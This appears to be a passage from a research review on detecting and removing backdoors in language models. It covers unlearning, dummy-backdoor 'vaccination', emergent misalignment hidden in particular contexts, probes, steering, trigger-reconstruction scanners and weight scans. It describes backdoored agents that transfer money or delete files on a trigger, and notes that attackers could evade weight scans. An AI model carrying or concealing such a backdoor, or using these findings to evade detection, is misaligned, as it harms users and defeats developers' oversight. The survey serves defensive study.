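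A small distance means the two kinds of training changed each part of the model by similar amounts. The target backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, and then failed abruptly. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success (1 would mean the two always rose and fell together) ranged from about 0.7 to 0.95 across the six models.

Developers can't use this measure to find an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger. Its correlations are also weaker evidence about why the unlearning spread than they seem. Any training that stops a backdoor must change the model's activity on the trigger, so some correlation would appear whatever the cause.

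The Gaperon models provide the most realistic test, since their two language-switching backdoors date from pretraining, while Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning one language switch removed the other, and unlearning the lower-case backdoor weakened both. Unlearning a backdoor added later can therefore help remove one from pretraining, at least for this combination.

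The triggers in the main experiment were all strings of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any such string. They tested one other kind of trigger, a row of emojis, for the positive-text backdoor. Unlearning the French backdoor barely affected the positive-text one, while unlearning the positive-text backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. But these two backdoors also had little effect on each other in the main experiment, so the test is weak evidence about whether the trigger's form matters.

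Unlearning did not noticeably harm general ability. After the various removals, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 62.1% and 62.7% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 62.8% for the control model trained on web text alone. Unlearning spread further when the team used more triggered examples or a higher learning rate, though a higher rate may also do more damage.

### Adding a backdoor in order to remove it

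These results suggest a defence for developers who don't know any trigger. They could add a backdoor with a trigger they choose and a harmless response, then train the model to unlearn it in the hope that any hidden backdoor disappears too. Bouger and colleagues compare this to vaccination. Huang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-8B agents doing simulated banking, office and everyday tasks.

In each experiment, the researchers first gave the agent an original backdoor, which made it take an unrequested action such as transferring money or deleting a file. They then added a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, acting as a defender who did not know about the first. Finally, they trained the agent to unlearn the second backdoor, using tasks that paired its trigger with a normal response.

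They ran the first two stages for 115 pairs of backdoors. In 15 of these, the second backdoor did not take hold. The other 100 ended as follows, before any unlearning:

| What happened to the original backdoor | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Redirected | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Survived | 15 |

The 56% success rate therefore applies to the 100 pairs in which the defender's backdoor worked. A developer knows their own trigger, so they can check whether their backdoor worked and try again if it didn't.

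In the 19 redirected cases, the agent still reacted to the original trigger but almost never took the original action. Despite the name, the original trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of them. This was more common when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages or two places. Some of the 56 "erased" backdoors were also redirected, because the original trigger set off the new action without the usual signs that the agent had noticed the trigger.

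Huang and colleagues chose the defender's action from the same list of harmful actions as the attacker's, so their results show how two harmful backdoors interact. Redirection would be a minor problem if the defender's action were harmless, but the researchers only assume that a harmless backdoor would behave the same way.

It is also unclear how much of the first step's success depended on adding a backdoor. Half of the examples in that step were ordinary tasks without a trigger, and Zhan and colleagues removed most of a backdoor by training on ordinary agent tasks alone. Huang and colleagues do not report training the backdoored agents on only the ordinary tasks.

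The second step removed almost all the backdoors that had survived the first. In 35 of the 40 runs with detailed results, the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5%. The choice of normal response seemed to matter. The defence succeeded in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, but in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and decline the harmful action. These 40 runs included a disproportionate number of backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so the figures overstate what unlearning achieved by itself.

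An original backdoor never survived the first step intact when its trigger was of the same type as the defender's. However, the agents had been trained to announce a trigger before acting on it, and all triggers of one type shared the same announcement. The second backdoor could have taken over the first through that shared phrase, which a real attacker would have no reason to include. Adding one backdoor for each plausible type of trigger therefore might not work against a real attack.

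Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. After the researchers installed two, three or four together, adding the defender's backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 originals (about 36%), although most of the additional survivors were redirected or weakened rather than intact. Unlearning the defender's backdoor then brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

A developer who has discovered one of the original triggers can skip the first step and unlearn that backdoor directly. In the models with several backdoors, unlearning one this way brought the success rate of 52 of the 60 others (87%) below 5%. The exceptions were concentrated in a few combinations, and in one of them another backdoor still worked every time. Finding one trigger is therefore very useful, but unlearning its backdoor does not guarantee that the others are gone.

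All these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, in one simulated environment, and the team used the same learning rate and training schedule for nearly all the defensive training. Unlearning with normal task completion lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points, and the original model had completed only 50% to 69% of them, depending on the setting. Adding a backdoor can do much more damage if the learning rate is too high. In a separate test of seven backdoors, the team's usual rate left two agents able to complete 4% or fewer of their ordinary tasks, though a lower rate preserved most of their ability.

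### Recognising a trigger and acting on it

For a backdoor to work, the model must be able to recognise the trigger and carry out the attacker's behaviour. Most experiments measure only the behaviour. Huang and colleagues could measure recognition separately because their agents announced triggers before acting. Their measure was the share of triggered prompts on which the announcement appeared.

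An agent can recognize a trigger without acting on it. Three agents trained to point out the defender's trigger and decline the harmful action did both every time. This is unsurprising, since the training rewarded it, but it proves that an agent can have a success rate of zero and still recognize the trigger every time. The redirected backdoors also show recognition without the harmful action, even though they weren't trained for that.

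The team used a method called the Jacobian lens to check whether an agent still detected its trigger when its output no longer showed it. The method estimates which next words the model's internal state at an intermediate layer makes more likely. In a newly backdoored agent that had just received its trigger, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35, the last third of the network. After the defence, the agent behaved normally on the same input and ordinary words dominated the final layers, but a few trigger-related words were still among the ten most likely at some layers.

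Huang and colleagues interpret these as traces of awareness of the original trigger. They may be right, but their evidence is one worked example, which could also be explained another way. Before the defence, trigger-related words were also prominent when the agent received a harmless input without the trigger, and they remained so until the last layer. The traces left afterwards could therefore be a general residue of the backdoor training, and the agent might not distinguish the old trigger from any other input. Comparing the repaired agent's internal state with and without the trigger would help settle this.

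If the repaired agents still recognise their triggers, the repair may be fragile, because later training would only have to attach a behaviour to a cue they already detect. Nobody has tested whether these agents relearn their backdoors faster than fresh agents learn them. Huang and colleagues note that in the earlier *Sleeper Agents* work, training against provocative inputs may have taught models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

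### Comparison with ordinary clean retraining

Two other papers compare adding and unlearning a backdoor with plain fine-tuning on the same models. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. They compared the method with fine-tuning on refusals. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, added two backdoors with neutral responses and trained the model to represent them similarly before unlearning both. Their comparison was with fine-tuning on clean examples of the task that the hidden backdoor affected, here judging whether film reviews were positive. These are the attack success rates:

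| Study and case | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Backdoor added and unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues, inserted string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, writing style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Iwahana and colleagues, sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |
| Lin and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 96% | 41% | 6% |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 90% | 4% |

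The first three rows are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the last three are averages over three triggers. In both papers the plain fine-tuning used corrective examples, so the new method outperformed a stronger baseline than fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Iwahana and colleagues ran each experiment once and tested it on 99 prompts, and their defence seems to have used more refusals in total than the plain fine-tuning. They also counted any answer without a recognisable refusal as a successful attack. They did not report what happens if the developer skips the first step and only trains the model to refuse requests containing an unfamiliar phrase. That would be simpler and safer, so it is worth testing whether it works as well.

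Iwahana and colleagues used 400 examples to add a backdoor and 200 to unlearn it, and the two steps took less than nine minutes in total on one GPU. By contrast, Souly and colleagues needed 100,000 ordinary examples to nearly eliminate a backdoor from a model of the same size. Fine-tuning on a few hundred corrective examples takes about as little compute as Iwahana's method. But that method also requires the developer to build the added backdoor and check that it works, which takes more effort than collecting clean text.

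Unlike retraining on ordinary data, adding and unlearning a backdoor may require knowing what the attacker wanted, though not the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows this, and they tested what happens when the assumption fails. They added a backdoor that made models insult the user, unlearned it, and measured a hidden backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests:

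| Model | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 84% |

The defence worked much better when the backdoors had the same aim, and this held for more than one aim. When the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B answer arithmetic problems wrongly, the defence raised accuracy on prompts with the hidden trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to the 72% on prompts without it. Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger shifts a model's internal activity and found a likely reason. Backdoors with the same aim caused shifts in similar directions in the middle and later layers, even when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style.

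The agent experiments seem to contradict this, because the defence worked even though the two backdoors always took different actions. But all those agents learned to announce a trigger and then interrupt the user's task with an unrequested command. They may have shared enough of a mechanism for unlearning to spread from one action to another. The French and lower-case backdoors studied by Bouger and colleagues also differ in content, but both change how the whole text is written.

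Lin and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim, and they also report success against backdoors that undo refusals. However, their defender has clean data from the task that the backdoor affects, which is a strong hint about that aim. A developer of a general-purpose assistant does not know which tasks a backdoor affects. Iwahana and colleagues suggest adding several backdoors with different aims, which would take more computation and might make the model less useful, but they have not tried it.

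The defence is also riskier because the developer's "dummy" backdoor must have a similar aim to the attacker's. To remove a backdoor that undoes refusals, Iwahana and colleagues trained the model to give harmful answers after their own trigger, so the dummy backdoor was as dangerous as the hidden one until they unlearned it. In one Qwen2.5-7B model, adding the dummy backdoor also raised compliance from 23% to 37% on harmful requests that contained no trigger. Unlearning reduced this to 1%, but a developer who stopped halfway or released the wrong checkpoint would have made the model worse. Neutral responses, like those Lin and colleagues used, avoid this danger but may be too unlike the attacker's intended responses for the defence to work.

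Developers can at least test whether their own backdoor is gone, because they know its trigger. Huang and colleagues removed theirs completely in 37 of 40 runs, and in the other three it still worked 1% to 2% of the time. The effect on ordinary performance varied by model. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, which scored helpfulness on a ten-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose slightly after the defence, while Mistral-7B's fell by about half a point from 4.6.

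None of these papers tested an attacker who expected the defence. Bouger et al. and Iwahana et al. both warn that such an attacker might design a backdoor that works differently inside the model from any that a defender is likely to add.

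## Checking that a backdoor has been removed when the trigger is unknown

The researchers who measured these repairs all knew the trigger, usually because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A developer who suspects that a real model has a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger. Good behaviour after retraining is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, since the model would probably have behaved just as well on the same prompts before retraining.

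### What a clean test result supports

Testing a model on a sample of prompts has the same limit as reading a sample of documents. By the rule of three, a developer who runs n tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 3/n of prompts of that kind. After 10,000 tests with no failures, this upper bound is about 0.03%.

For a backdoor, however, the failure rate is a product of two numbers:

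failure rate = t · s

Here t is the share of prompts that contain the trigger and s is the attack success rate. A test with no failures puts an upper limit only on the product of t and s. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a backdoor that works every time causes one failure per million prompts on average, and the developer would need to test about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the test prompts never contain the trigger, t is zero and the developer can't learn anything about s from any number of tests. An attacker can put the trigger in every prompt, which makes the failure rate equal to s.

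Letting the model write its own test prompts may not help much. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 passages the model wrote freely, only one was relevant to the backdoor, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger it.

The 3/n limit also holds only if the tests are independent, and repeated tries of one prompt are not. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the weaker trigger affected about a tenth of prompts and worked on about 17% of tries with those prompts. At these rates, someone who knew the trigger and ran 100 tests would have an 84% chance of seeing the backdoor if they used 100 different prompts, but only a 61% chance if they tried ten prompts ten times each.

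### Erased, suppressed or confined to certain contexts

Retraining may erase a backdoor, so that the trigger has no more effect than any other text. It may instead suppress the behaviour only on inputs like those in the retraining data, and unfamiliar wording or later training could then bring it back. Or the behaviour may still appear when a prompt resembles the poisoned data, even without the exact trigger. Testing with ordinary prompts can't distinguish these outcomes. Even knowing the trigger may not be enough to tell erasure from suppression, since Huang and colleagues' repaired agents may have kept internal traces of the backdoor.

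Dubiński and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that misbehaviour can survive in particular contexts. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave much more widely, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. In their experiments on adding benign data, the cue was whatever distinguished the bad training examples from the good ones, rather than a trigger phrase that someone had planted.

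In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. They then asked eight general questions, 100 times each, in an ordinary version and in a version that mentioned fish or the sea. When fish recipes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

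The ordinary test would be misleading. If a model gives a hundred good answers to a user bored on a road trip, the rule of three puts its misalignment rate for that question below about 3%, but the rate for the fishing trip was almost three times that limit.

Another experiment combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Here the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, which resembled the coding examples. The researchers also tried something closer to clean retraining, by fine-tuning on insecure code first and on up to 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards. These are the shares of misaligned answers from GPT-4o:

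| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary questions | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | About 0.1% | 0.41% |

GPT-4.1 did worse on the two mixtures, with 31.2% and 43.3% misaligned answers under the coding instruction and at most 2.1% without it.

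Mixing in benign data mostly hid the misbehaviour, while training on benign data afterwards removed nearly all of it. The remaining 0.41% is roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, mainly on two of the eight questions, whereas the original model gave none. This is fairly encouraging for clean retraining, but a tester who hadn't thought of the coding instruction would have seen almost no sign of the problem, and one who had would still have needed about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

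The cue does not have to match the training data exactly. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting and found that instructions meaning the opposite of the one used in training could still bring out the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues found that an approximate trigger, absent from training, produced part of the effect. A developer who still has the suspect data should therefore write test prompts that imitate its topics, formats and instructions, including some loose variations.

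### Probes and steering

Other checks examine the inside of the model. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple classifiers called probes could use a *Sleeper Agents* model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. The researchers trained the probes on generic pairs, such as yes and no answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, so they didn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

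Such a probe is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to certifying a repair. It detects a backdoor only when the backdoor is active, so it will miss one that survived the repair if the test prompts don't contain the trigger.

A probe also gives a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with misbehaviour, which suggests a way of switching a backdoor off. In activation steering, a developer shifts the activity along a chosen direction while the model runs:

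h′ = h + α·d

Here h is the activity at one layer, d is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported trying this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a defender would need the trigger to build it.

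The comparison with random directions is an important control because a strong enough push in any direction will disturb a model and may stop the backdoor by accident. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, which was about detection. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that, in models with language-switching backdoors, some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch.

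Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested a similar probe direction on six backdoors. Pushing against the direction reduced the backdoors' success by 1% to 44%. Pushing along it produced the bad behaviour on 41% to 100% of prompts without a trigger. The direction could cause misbehaviour, but pushing against it usually left the backdoor working.

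The same team had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. They found five features that changed markedly in at least two of three known backdoors, then suppressed each feature in models with four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature eliminated a refusal backdoor and reduced by 81% another that gave harmful advice to users in a particular country. It had no effect on a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, but suppressing a different feature reduced that backdoor by 96%. A defender could look for such features by planting their own backdoors, but without the hidden trigger they couldn't measure whether suppressing a feature had worked.

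### Reconstructing the trigger

If a developer could recover the trigger from the model, they could test the repair directly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. It first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. These outputs often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

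The scanner then picks out recurring strings and scores them on three signs of a trigger: the attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the string are low, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's usual answer. Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner worked on 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and on five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. In the five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed, the candidate triggers had almost no effect, so those models looked much like clean ones.

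The search doesn't require knowledge of the attacker's aim, but the last step relies on some assumptions about that aim. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, and other behaviours would need their own tests. However, the scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

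The scanner was tested mainly on fixed trigger phrases, in models of up to 14 billion parameters that had learned their backdoors during fine-tuning. As the Harry Potter example suggests, a trigger that is a topic or a tone may never appear as a recurring string. The models were also freshly backdoored, and nobody had tried to repair them. Clean retraining might stop a model from reproducing the poisoned examples before it stops the model from responding to the trigger. A developer should therefore scan a suspect model both before and after retraining, since the first scan may reveal a trigger that the second would miss.

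In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test what defenders can do when they know the harmful behaviour but not the trigger. Three methods used the model's gradients to search for a prompt that produces the behaviour, but they never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, the methods found jailbreaks, which are strings that undo a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

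A simpler search did better. The team added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But a real defender couldn't be sure that the candidates included the trigger. Trying every token in the vocabulary would cover one-token triggers, but it would require well over ten million responses per model, and the same approach would be infeasible for phrases of several words.

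A high score did not prove there was a backdoor either. In one model, 344 other tokens undid refusals more often than the planted trigger did. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.

In an accompanying article, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Models respond harmlessly to countless cues, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins by asking for Spanish, so a search for every response to a cue would mostly find harmless ones. The results of Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the claim is too strong for backdoors that leave memorised text behind. The claim is more convincing for triggers based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from models' internal activity and succeeded only with toy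 backdoors, even though they knew what behaviour the triggers caused.

### Scanning the weights

A developer can also look for a backdoor in a suspect model's weights, its learned parameters, without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) is based on the idea that learning to detect a trigger must change how a model's early layers process the trigger's tokens. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary.

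That measurement alone is nearly useless, because ordinary fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model:

token's score = (suspect's value − clean average) / clean standard deviation

The token with the highest score was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor.

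When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan had detected a by-product of the backdoor, not the mechanism behind it. Retraining could therefore remove that by-product and leave the backdoor intact, so a clean weight scan after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked.

Larger models seem harder to scan. Khilar cites a detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. According to Khilar, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, reached a similar conclusion about weight analysis in general.

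Other methods that compare a model with its earlier version examine its activity or monitor it in use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that differences in activity on the first few tokens of random text can reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses changes in the weights to choose which internal directions to monitor. According to Khilar, this method flagged 56% to 100% of prompts that activated a backdoor and at most about 1% of other prompts. Like a probe, it can detect a backdoor when it is triggered but can't show beforehand that none exists.

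All these comparisons require a trustworthy earlier version of the model. A developer may have one if the poison entered during fine-tuning, but if it entered early in pretraining, every later checkpoint may contain the backdoor. People can also implant a backdoor by editing weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that leading AI agents can identify such anomalous edits.

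### What a credible claim of repair would report

A developer who claims to have repaired a model should say which kinds of trigger they tested. Testing a thousand odd phrases does not replace testing writing styles, topics, dates and formats. They should also list the contexts they copied from the suspect data and any scans they ran before and after the repair.

A stronger test would use backdoors with known triggers. One team could plant several kinds in copies of the suspect model, and another could apply the proposed repair without learning the triggers. The first team could then measure what survived. Here, n in the rule of three is the number of planted backdoors. If the first team planted 20 and the repair removed them all, up to 14% of similar backdoors might still survive it, however many prompts the testers used for each. The hidden backdoor might also differ from all the planted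 ones.

Evaluators should report the number of different prompts, the number of tries per prompt, the failure rate per try, and the share of prompts with at least one failure. An average alone could hide a rare but dangerous action.

Developers should repeat these tests after every later training stage. Lai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a rare hidden behaviour common, so a test result from before that stage doesn't apply to the finished model.

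Finally, the developer should report what the repair did to the model's other abilities, compared with an unpoisoned model that received the same treatment. A model that answers every triggered prompt with nonsense has an attack success rate of zero, but it isn't repaired. Multiple-choice benchmarks may miss such damage, since Harabor and colleagues found that they can miss harm that steering does to a model's written answers. The comparison should therefore include written answers, with and without the triggers tested.
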